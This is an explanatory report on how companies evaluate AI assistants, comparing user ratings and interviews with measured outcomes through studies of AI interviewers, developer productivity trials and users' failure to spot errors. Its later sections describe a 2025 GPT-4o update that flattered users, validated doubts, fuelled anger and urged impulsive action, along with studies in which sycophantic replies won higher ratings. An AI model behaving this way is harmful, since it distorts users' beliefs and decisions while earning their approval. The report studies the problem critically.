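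People's accounts also differed from Anthropic's usage data. In the interviews, 65% of participants said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. When Anthropic classified actual conversations with Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. People may like to think of themselves as collaborating. They may also have edited Claude's output after the chat ended, which the logs wouldn't show, or used other companies' assistants for collaborative work. The interviews and logs also covered different groups of people. Finally, the interview figures are percentages of people and the log figures are percentages of tasks, so someone who mostly collaborates with an assistant might still hand over half her tasks to it.

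A team that has both interviews and logs for the same people can avoid most of these problems. If a tenant says she always rewrites her letters, the interviewer can ask for the one she sent.

Almost 98% of participants rated their satisfaction with the AI interviewer at least 5 out of 7, and 99% would recommend the format. These ratings call for the same caution as a chatbot's score of 4.58, and they don't show whether the interviews captured what people thought.

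### Spoken or typed answers

Letting people speak is an obvious way to get longer answers, since most people talk faster than they type. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 AI-led interviews in which people spoke, typed or could choose between the two. Those who spoke used 236% more words than those who typed, and their answers received 28% more thematic codes. People who could choose fell in between.

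The spoken interviews contained about 3.4 times as many words but only 1.3 times as many codes. Much of the extra talk must have been repetition, filler or detail about points the person had already made. The detail can be valuable, because it may include an example that makes a vague complaint like "it was cold" specific enough to use as a criterion. But a team that measures its interviews by word count will overestimate how much it gained from using voice.

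The three groups gave similar ratings for ease of use, the interviewer's empathy and their own willingness to open up. Yet 55% of participants would rather type, for comfort and privacy. For example, a tenant on a bus may not want to discuss her rent arrears aloud. Offering both speech and typing is a sensible default, but the team should be cautious when comparing spoken answers with typed ones, because a longer answer can contain more complaints.

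The study ran on the platform of Glaut, a company that sells AI interviews. Valli is Glaut's head of research, according to the programme note for her talk *Static Online Surveys vs AI-Moderated Interviews*.

### AI and human interviewers compared

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students in Copenhagen to an AI or a human interviewer. Everyone used the same typed chat and discussed times when they had needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but weren't experts.

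| Measure | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Text from each participant | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Text per answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were (out of 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

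The differences in text per answer and in specificity could be due to chance. But the study had so few participants that it can't rule out that human interviewers got answers up to 0.7 points more specific. Typing also held the human interviewers back, since they couldn't use tone of voice and spent much of the time composing questions. The AI, though, was a small model that can run on a researcher's own computer, so a stronger one might do better. The model also needed supervision. On the first day it repeated questions and once wrote long passages about something else, and the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day.

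*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which American homeowners spoke for about half an hour about windows and doors. An AI interviewed 139 of them, human professionals interviewed 24, and 154 recorded answers to fixed questions with no follow-ups. The AI got longer, broader and deeper answers than the fixed questions did. It matched the professionals on depth and covered more themes, but people sounded more positive and engaged when they spoke to a person.

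The researchers gave each group a budget of about $5,000. An AI interview cost about $33, including the participant's payment, while a professional interviewer charged about $150 for half an hour, plus the participant's payment. The AI interviews uncovered the most customer needs. A larger number of interviews can make up for lower quality in each one. If 5% of customers have a particular need and all of them mention it, 24 professional interviews have a 71% chance of finding it. If the AI gets only half of those customers to mention it, 139 AI interviews still have a 97% chance.

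The homeowners who spoke to professionals were recruited separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. These homeowners had to book a time and turn up, which may have selected for keener people.

Nesta, a British research foundation, had a worse experience with almost 200 AI-led interviews. Its *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?* describes answers of only a few words, too few follow-up questions, and single human interviews that were as informative as dozens of AI ones. If that is typical, AI interviews are poor value even at a fifth of the price. Nesta's AI interviews lasted about 15 minutes, half as long as those in the homeowner study, which may explain part of the difference. Nesta was also reporting impressions, not the results of a controlled comparison.

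### Objections and replies

The best-supported objection to AI interviewers is that they probe too shallowly. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified all 428 things that an AI voice interviewer said to 15 students. Only 4.9% were probes that asked for an example or more detail, while 27% were acknowledgments such as "wow, that's interesting". Of the turns with a question, 29% contained several, although the researchers had told the model to ask one at a time. Students often answered the first and forgot the rest. Some also made less effort for a machine, and one "didn't feel the need to delve deeper".

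The study used a 2025 model with a short prompt, and the results for homeowners show that AI interviewers can do better. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each question before the interviewer asks it, to make sure it is a single question that follows up on the last answer. But more probing isn't always better. In Ivey and colleagues' interviews, repetitive questions were the most common cause of a bad experience, and one participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) found that a chatbot's probes made the survey answers of 1,800 people more detailed but their experience slightly worse. A reasonable rule is to require at least one probe on the two or three topics that matter most and to accept "I don't know" the first time.

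Participants may use a chatbot to write their answers. Nesta found that some people treated the interview as a test and looked things up with ChatGPT. Guven and colleagues avoided this by holding every interview on site, but that gives up much of the convenience of AI interviews. It helps to ask about things a chatbot wouldn't know, such as what a tenant did with a letter after copying it. Paying a flat fee doesn't solve the problem, because someone who wants only the voucher will still rush.

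Self-selection is harder to fix. CLUE interviewed crowd workers, and Anthropic's larger study interviewed people who already used Claude and accepted an invitation to talk to it. People who stopped using an assistant because they dislike talking to machines are unlikely to agree to an AI interview. But AI interviews can reach some people whom human researchers miss, such as shift workers and those who would rather speak another language. The team should invite a random selection of users, record who declines, and offer a human interviewer to anyone who prefers one.

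An AI interview also raises privacy problems, since the model receives both the tenant's original chat and whatever she adds about it. Running the model on the team's own server, as Guven and colleagues did, keeps both from an outside provider. It also prevents a provider from changing the model halfway through the study, which could make later interviews differ from earlier ones. If an outside provider runs the model, the consent form should name the provider and state whether it may train on the answers. Before participants agree to take part, Anthropic tells them how it plans to use their responses.

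People may tell an AI interviewer something that needs a human response. Nesta's *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups* describes automatically flagging each reference to self-harm or domestic violence in interviews with parents of young children, so that a person can review it. It also warns that participants may mistake the interviewer for a support service. A tenant facing eviction could easily make that mistake, so the interviewer should say at the start that it can't help with her case and give her the number of someone who can.

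When a company's own model interviews users about the company's product, participants may be polite, as they are with a human interviewer who built the product, and the model may ask gentle questions or code criticism leniently. Anthropic also put its hypotheses about each group into the instructions for planning the interviews, which could steer the questions towards confirming them. None of the studies here measures the size of these effects. In the CLUE study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the answers by topic and still had the lowest score for general remarks, so models don't always favour themselves.

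Several precautions take little effort. CLUE hid the name of the model under discussion. Anthropic published the transcripts from its 1,250 interviews, so outsiders can check its reading of them. A company can also have another firm's model code the answers, and have people code a sample without knowing which product it concerns. The interviewer should stay neutral after praise. CLUE's sample interview contains several replies like "That's great to hear", which show the user what kind of answer is welcome.

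### When to use which

Human interviewers are better while the team doesn't yet know what users care about. The criterion about threats, offers and promises emerged because the interviewer thought to ask the tenant about the deadline, which she also hadn't requested. An AI might ask the same question, but a team that has never spoken to its users can't tell when the AI has missed one like it. Human interviewers should also talk to people who avoid AI or struggle with it, and to anyone who may need help.

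AI interviews are most useful once the team has a list of criteria and wants to know how they vary among users. The company could interview a few hundred tenants to see whether unwanted threats bother people with friendly landlords more than people already in a dispute, or whether users who speak other languages have the same complaint. A survey with fixed wording is a cheaper way to estimate how many users dislike such threats, and its results are easier to interpret because everyone answers the same question.

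Fixed open questions are sometimes enough. Deng and colleagues used each homeowner's answers to build a model that predicted her reactions to adverts. The longer AI interviews gave no better predictions than the fixed questions. If the company only wants to know which part of a letter people change first, it can ask on the feedback form.

A mixed study doesn't have to cost much. At the prices in the homeowner study, twelve interviews by professionals and a hundred by an AI would cost about $5,300. The team would do the human interviews first and use the findings to write the AI's interview guide. It would then read the first ten AI transcripts in full and fix any questions that people misunderstood before inviting the other ninety people.

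## Checking users' judgments against results

Suppose the company behind the tenants' assistant runs all 112 interviews, and 90 tenants say that its letters save them time and get better results. This is good evidence of what tenants believe, but much weaker evidence about time and results. Hardly any of them will have timed themselves writing the same letter with and without the assistant, and none can know how the landlord would have answered a different letter. Interviewing more tenants wouldn't fix this if they are all guessing in the same way.

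Votes and interviews both rely on self-report, so both can be wrong in the same way. This is most likely when users can't see the fault (such as a false statement about housing law), when the result comes weeks later, or when users are asked how much difference the assistant made. They will still answer, but they may judge by something they can feel, such as how easy the work was. To check their answers, a team needs to measure outcomes, and a few studies have done this while also collecting users' opinions.

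### An assistant that made people set goals first

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) had 297 American workers each write two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work at a client company.

For the first brief, the researchers randomly gave 153 people an extra planning aid. After each person typed a request, one panel prompted them for their message, intended reader and desired effect. Another panel then offered ways to analyse the problem, structure the text and cover important points. The assistant wrote a draft only after these steps. The other 144 people had an ordinary chat beside an editable document, and everyone used that setup for the second brief.

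The aid improved scores on the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If the scores follow a normal curve, an essay written with the aid would beat one written without it about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On the second brief, when nobody had the aid, people who had used it before still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't.

Yet people with the aid rated the AI as less helpful (b = −0.342, meaning about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale after adjusting for earlier AI use and writing skill). They also felt less in control (b = −0.251). Other measures show what they gained and what it cost them:

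| Measure | Ordinary chat | Planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 16.4 minutes | 27.8 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.6 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Mental load, first brief (1 to 10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Mental load, second brief (1 to 10) | 3.93 | 4.08 |
| Clarity and structure of prompts, second brief (out of 39) | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| Remembered the topic of the first brief | 46% | 65% |
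| Remembered the topic of the second brief | 38% | 54% |

A company that compared these two versions by their thumbs-up rates would probably have dropped the aid. But users didn't necessarily misjudge it. Each person had written only one brief when they gave their rating, so nobody could compare the two versions. Using the aid also took 11 extra minutes and raised the quality score by only 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 4. Someone who just wants a finished brief could reasonably call the aid unhelpful.

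The quality scores also need some caution because they came from an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, which marked seven criteria. In a trial run it had favoured essays with more headings, so the researchers removed the formatting before the final scoring. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters on 107 essays that both scored (0.46, where 1 is perfect). It doesn't seem to have exaggerated the benefit, since the human ratings of those essays showed an advantage of about 0.44 points for each brief and the judge's scores showed only 0.07. However, the human raters saw the essays with their headings and lists, which may have swayed them. Their ratings showed the largest gain in feasibility, whereas the judge's scores on the first brief showed the clearest gains in argument, evidence and impact.

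The researchers didn't publish their plan of analysis beforehand (preregistration), so readers can't check whether they chose this analysis after seeing the data. This matters most for the second brief, where the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

The memory results are the least reliable. Only 159 people, about half, came back for the test three days later. Similar shares returned from both groups, but those who returned may have cared more about the task. The estimate is also very imprecise. The odds of remembering the first topic could be anywhere from 1.2 to 21 times as high with the aid. The test was also easy, because naming the topic of the other brief counted as correct too.

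After the first brief, people with the aid were more likely to report breaking the task into smaller steps, but no more likely to report setting clearer goals. Their prompts for the second brief showed more of both. An interviewer who asked what they had learned might have heard only about the steps. The logs also show that 40% of all participants had pasted in much of the task's wording, despite a bonus for the best briefs.

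Participants' open comments help explain the low ratings, although the researchers didn't analyse them systematically. The most common complaint was having to specify everything at the start, "in a short time to meet requirements". Some people found it hard to choose between goals, such as whether to persuade or to appeal to emotion. Others wanted more control over revision, for example by locking sentences they liked. With only the scores, the company would have to choose between the version that produced better essays and the one that users liked more. Based on the comments, it could try a third version that spreads the questions over several drafts and explains why each choice matters.

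### Developers who thought they were faster

Users can also misjudge how long tasks take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

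For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and results work out as follows:

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes (95% interval: 102 to 139) |

The developers estimated time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task because the developer does it either with AI or without it.

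Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Developers recorded how long they spent on each task, so the measured times were also self-reported. But writing down the time for a task just finished is easier than judging the overall effect of AI months later, and other ways of measuring the time gave similar results.

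This trial does not show that AI slows programmers down today. The tools it tested are now far out of date, and the developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well. Even at the time, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than the slowdown.

METR's next trial, which began in August 2025, used newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with anything from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown.

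The true speed-up is probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much.

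Surveys from the same period give much larger figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the dashboard isn't worth a week's work.

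The survey researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. This check is small and informal, but it takes little effort, and any team that hears a dramatic claim in an interview can ask to see the work. As of May 2026, METR's own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

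A newer design lets every participant use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants all had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The researchers measured progress by the script's running time, so they didn't have to rely on participants' guesses about how much the model had helped. The pilot doesn't show how either model compares with working without AI, but a company choosing between two versions of an assistant doesn't need that comparison.

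### Errors that users miss

Users bring up accuracy in interviews about almost every kind of task, but they may not recognize it. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) tested this with online workers in late 2023. They wrote several versions of answers to the same questions and planted faults in some. One answer recommended a region of Spain for its Malbec, a wine that the region doesn't produce. Each worker saw ten questions, each with one answer, and rated the answers on four-point scales.

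In the experiment on facts, workers failed to recognize errors in the answers, and they were no less confident in an answer when its source was missing or invalid. In a separate experiment on balance, they were better at noticing answers that covered only one view or gave it most of the space. Overall, their satisfaction depended mostly on whether an answer covered a range of views, not on whether it was correct.

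The workers should have had an easier job than ordinary users. The researchers had made the errors easy to detect, and they asked directly about factual correctness, which an assistant rarely does. But the workers judged answers to other people's questions and had nothing to lose by being wrong, whereas someone planning a real trip to Spain might look up the wine. People may also have become more suspicious of AI answers since 2023.

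Users can check facts about their own lives more easily than other facts. A tenant reviewing a letter about her deposit can catch a wrong move-in date if she reads carefully. But she probably doesn't know how many days her landlord has to return the deposit, so a wrong number would look as convincing as the right one. If she says the letter was accurate, the interviewer needs to follow up, because she may mean only that the parts she recognized were right.

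### Liking a prompt and benefiting from it

An assistant is sometimes meant to change how users feel, and a study can test this by asking about their wellbeing before and after they use it. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) did this with 401 people who spent at least 15 minutes writing about things or people they were grateful for. For about half of them, the AI asked questions to help them reflect, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. For the others, it suggested their next words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

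The questions had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and 110 of the 199 people who could use them did so at least once. They liked about 87% of the questions they rated. The researchers then compared each person's share of thumbs up with other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Rating of the experience of using the system | 0.33 |
| Change in life satisfaction | 0.07 |
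| Change in balance of positive and negative feelings | 0.15 |
| Change in gratitude | −0.04 |
| Change in moral elevation (feeling moved or uplifted) | −0.09 |

Only the first of these correlations was statistically significant. People who liked the questions more also enjoyed the system more, but there was no sign that they benefited more. A small link could still exist, since a study of 110 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time. The wellbeing scores were also self-reported minutes after the writing, so they can't show whether anyone felt better a week later. Because every participant used the AI, the study can't show whether it contributed to the gains.

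The other group showed a similar pattern. People who accepted more of the suggested words rated the experience more highly (a correlation of 0.22) but felt that less of the text was their own (−0.43). Their wellbeing didn't improve significantly more than that of people who accepted fewer.

People who got suggested words gave the system better ratings than those who got questions, and their positive feelings also rose more. So ratings may sometimes show which version of a system is better, even though they are a poor guide to which individuals benefited. A team has to measure both ratings and benefits to know whether they agree.

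### What users can judge, and when

These results suggest sorting criteria by what someone would need to know to judge them:

| When a judgment is possible | Criteria | Example from the tenants' letters |
|---|---|---|
| At once, by the user | Tone, length, felt effort, facts about the user's own life | The letter is cold, or three pages long |
| Later, by the user | Whether the advice worked, whether hidden mistakes caused trouble | The landlord replied, or pointed out a wrong sum |
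| With an expert | Unfamiliar facts, whether a source supports the claim, risks the user can't see | The letter misstates the rules on deposits |
| Only by comparison | Time saved, improvement in the work | The tenant would have finished sooner by herself |

A user's first reaction is good evidence about the tone and length of a response, even if she made up her reason for it afterwards. Users also know best how hard a task felt, but they can misjudge how long it took. In a METR study, developers believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had actually slowed them down.

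Judging whether an answer is balanced is partly a job for experts. A reader can see that an answer gives one opinion four sentences and another only one, but she can't notice that it left out an opinion unless she already knows that opinion exists.

The table also shows which questions to leave out of an interview. If the team asks a tenant whether the letter was legally correct, it can't use her answer and may mistakenly believe it has tested accuracy. It's better to ask whether she checked anything, and how.

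### Checking a claim from an interview

A team can't check every remark, but it should check any claim that would change its decision. The procedure has five steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false. "It saves me time" becomes "tenants finish a letter sooner with the assistant than without it".
2. Pair it with a check. Logs suit claims about what people did, a blind test of the work suits claims about quality, and a delayed follow-up suits claims about consequences.
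3. Write down the measure, and the smallest difference that would matter, before looking at any results.
4. If the claim is about a difference, assign people at random to two versions, or to working with and without the assistant.
5. Report how many people dropped out of each group, and compare them with those who stayed.

For the tenants' assistant, the checks might look like this:

| What tenants say | How to check it | What to conclude if the check disagrees |
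|---|---|---|
| "I rewrite most of it" | Compare the draft with the letter she sent | She changed little, but the changes may have mattered or taken effort |
| "It saves me time" | Time people on the same invented dispute, with and without the assistant | It feels quicker but isn't, so find out where the minutes go |
| "The facts are right" | Have a housing adviser mark the letters without knowing which version wrote them | Tenants can't see these errors, so accuracy needs regular expert checks |
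| "It worked" | Ask three weeks later whether the landlord did what she wanted | Her first impression doesn't predict the result |

Each kind of check has a weakness. Logs miss work done outside the assistant, but they can still put limits on a claim. METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with a coding agent to see whether the transcripts could set an upper bound on the productivity gain. Giving tenants an invented deposit dispute ensures that they all do the same task, but they have less reason to take care over it than over their own deposits.

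Delayed follow-ups are the noisiest, because a landlord's reply depends on much more than the letter. Suppose half of landlords reply within two weeks, and the company wants to detect a rise to 60%. It needs about 400 letters from each version, by the rule of thumb for comparing two rates. A single message asking "Did your landlord reply?" will get more answers than a long survey, but people with good news may be more likely to answer. The team should send everybody one reminder and not count a missing answer as a failure.

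When a user's claim conflicts with a check, the team should make sure both are about the same thing. A tenant who says the assistant saves her time may mean that she no longer puts off writing for a week, which a stopwatch wouldn't record. The team should also look for faults in the check, such as a judge that favors answers with headings or participants who withhold certain tasks. If the check still seems sound, the team should rely on it for the result and on the tenant's account for her experience.

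The company can then show the user where the log differs from her memory. If the log shows that she spent 25 minutes on a letter she remembers taking ten, going through it together may reveal that she spent 15 minutes checking sums, which she thinks of as part of renting rather than part of using the assistant. The company would then know to make the sums easier to check.

A user can be right about a result even if the assistant didn't cause it. A tenant may say that a letter written with the assistant's help worked, and her landlord may have replied, but he might have replied to any letter. Showing that the assistant caused the result requires comparing randomly assigned groups.

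### When ease and control are the point

Users' feelings matter in their own right, even when they are a faulty measure of results. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person can reasonably prefer 119 easy minutes to 100 tiring ones. By late 2025, developers were turning down $50 an hour because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and the answers varied widely.

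Control matters in the same way, since somebody writing a letter of thanks may care more that the words are her own than that they are good. Finding the words may also be part of how gratitude writing helps people, so an assistant that takes over could make the exercise easier but less beneficial. How a tool feels to users also matters in practice because, as Kewenig and colleagues point out, people who have the choice will probably decline one that feels unhelpful and so get none of its benefits.

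Ease and control are worth measuring because users can reasonably value them, but they aren't evidence of quality. A tenant may prefer a pleasant half hour with an assistant to a quick ten minutes, but her enjoyment doesn't make the deposit rules in her letter correct. Users also can't decide that their own enjoyment matters more than the result when a colleague has to fix their report or a patient relies on their summary.

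The company should therefore report tenants' ratings of ease and control separately from the adviser's marks and the landlords' replies. Suppose tenants get more replies when the assistant first asks about their goals, but find its five questions tiresome. The company could try asking only the question that changes the letter most, let tenants skip it, and measure replies and annoyance again.

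## Deciding when ratings and interviews disagree

A company deciding whether to release a new version of its assistant may have conflicting evidence. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The user data favoured the update, but some of OpenAI's own expert testers had doubts. OpenAI relied on the user data, released the update and had to reverse it within days.

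### The GPT-4o update

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published its account of what went wrong. It trains its models to write answers that score well on reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe or helpful. Each signal has a weight, so adding a new one can reduce the influence of the others.

OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs votes, which seemed reasonable because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

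Before the release, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, which don't involve users | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | The release process didn't have one |

OpenAI's expert testers spend a lot of time talking to each new model and know the company's written principles for how it should behave. Some worried about the update's tone and style, but OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The company had to decide whether to hold back a version with good results because of the testers' concerns. It released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

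The rollout ran from Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each chat. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update, which staff called HH, stood out among several candidates in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said that this team had set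 up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that nobody flagged it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the version that OpenAI restored was one of them. A company that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a fault that grows slightly with every update.

Expert testers gave the warning about HH. OpenAI's account doesn't mention interviewing users before the release, so the case can't show that interviews would have caught the problem. It does support investigating any qualitative evidence that conflicts with the numbers. But one case is weak evidence that testers' hunches are usually right, because hunches that turn out to be wrong are rarely reported.

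### Votes in training and votes in the release decision

In this case, thumbs votes helped shape the model's answers during training, and they were also among the A/B test figures considered in the release decision.

Leaving the votes out of training wouldn't have fixed how OpenAI decided to release the model. The other changes might still have produced a sycophantic model, and it would probably still have done well in the A/B test. Even with the votes in training, OpenAI might have found the fault before the release if it had waited until somebody could explain the testers' unease.

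Training a model on votes also makes them less informative when a company decides whether to release it. A model trained to earn thumbs up should earn more of them, whether by giving better answers or by praising users. The company therefore needs some other evidence to make that decision.

### Whether people prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophantic answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

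The table shows the estimated effect of a reply that took the participant's side, in points on a seven-point scale:

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
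| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make peace. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like didn't significantly change its effect on their judgment. A company that toned down gushing language after complaints could still have an assistant that tells everyone they are right.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, though. The critical chatbot in the third experiment had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of those users were presumably in the right and had good reason to dislike the chatbot. The results show that people prefer support to condemnation, but it's less clear how they would rate flattery against balanced advice.

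*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is better designed to answer that question. It compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that offers several perspectives, and two of its studies add an assistant that questions the user's views.

Interviews can also miss flattery. In the third experiment, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as those who used the critical one did. An interviewer who asked whether the chatbot was honest couldn't have told from the answers which one a participant had used.

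More specific questions seem to work better. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire that measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. Participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. The gap on excitement alone was only about half a standard deviation, so an evaluator who looks only for excitement will miss most of the difference. However, these chatbots were designed to differ, and people may not notice the smaller change that an ordinary update brings.

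### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic looked for a related problem, disempowerment, in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It counts a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, shifts her value judgments away from her own values, or leads her to act against those values. Because researchers usually can't see what a user does after a chat, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each conversation's potential for these effects. Severe potential was rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions.

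The researchers then turned to the rated conversations described earlier. Those with moderate or severe potential had an above-average thumbs-up rate for all three kinds of distortion. The picture changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened:

| Signs in the conversation | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| The user adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user accepted a value judgment that wasn't her own | Well below average |
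| The user acted against her values, for example by sending a message the AI wrote | Well below average |

Some people who had sent such messages to a partner or relative came back to say things like "I should have listened to my intuition". A vote cast before they sent the message would have missed this regret. But the low rates for actions and value judgments are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. The high rate for false beliefs is more worrying, since a user who still holds the belief has no reason to change her vote and would praise the assistant in an interview too.

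Sharma and colleagues point out that users in their study voted on whole conversations, and that nobody knows how those users would have rated a more careful answer. They also leave open the possibility that people do want to defer to an assistant.

The same researchers tested whether training is likely to reinforce the problem. They used a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer and supplies a reward signal for training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers that took over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So this preference model was less risky than the raw votes would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The result is rough because the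 automatic grading was noisy.

### What the laboratories have changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some versions on volunteers first and announce even small updates. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs votes as a reward signal or to interview users before a release. The volunteers could provide evidence similar to that from interviews, although people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably keener on it than most.

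OpenAI seems to have made some progress with GPT-5, released in August 2025, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. A company can have a good sycophancy test and still be under strong pressure to release whatever brings people back.

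Anthropic reported in January 2026 that sycophancy had declined across generations of its models but hadn't disappeared. Sharma and colleagues wrote that human feedback was still central to training assistants, and suggested investigating training methods based on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. Neither account describes a laboratory that routinely interviews users before a release.

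### Which evidence should block a release

A company can avoid arguing over each disagreement between ratings and interviews by agreeing on a rule in advance. A sensible rule is that no single good result is enough to approve a release, a credible warning is enough to delay it for a test, and a failed test blocks it.

| Evidence | When it should stop the release | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
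| Thumbs votes | The rate drops sharply compared with the current version | Approving the release, however much the rate rises |
| User interviews | Several people independently describe the same serious fault, with examples | More than a delay until the team has tested for the fault |
| Expert testers | An answer breaks a written principle, or several testers share a doubt they can't explain | An indefinite delay based on a feeling |
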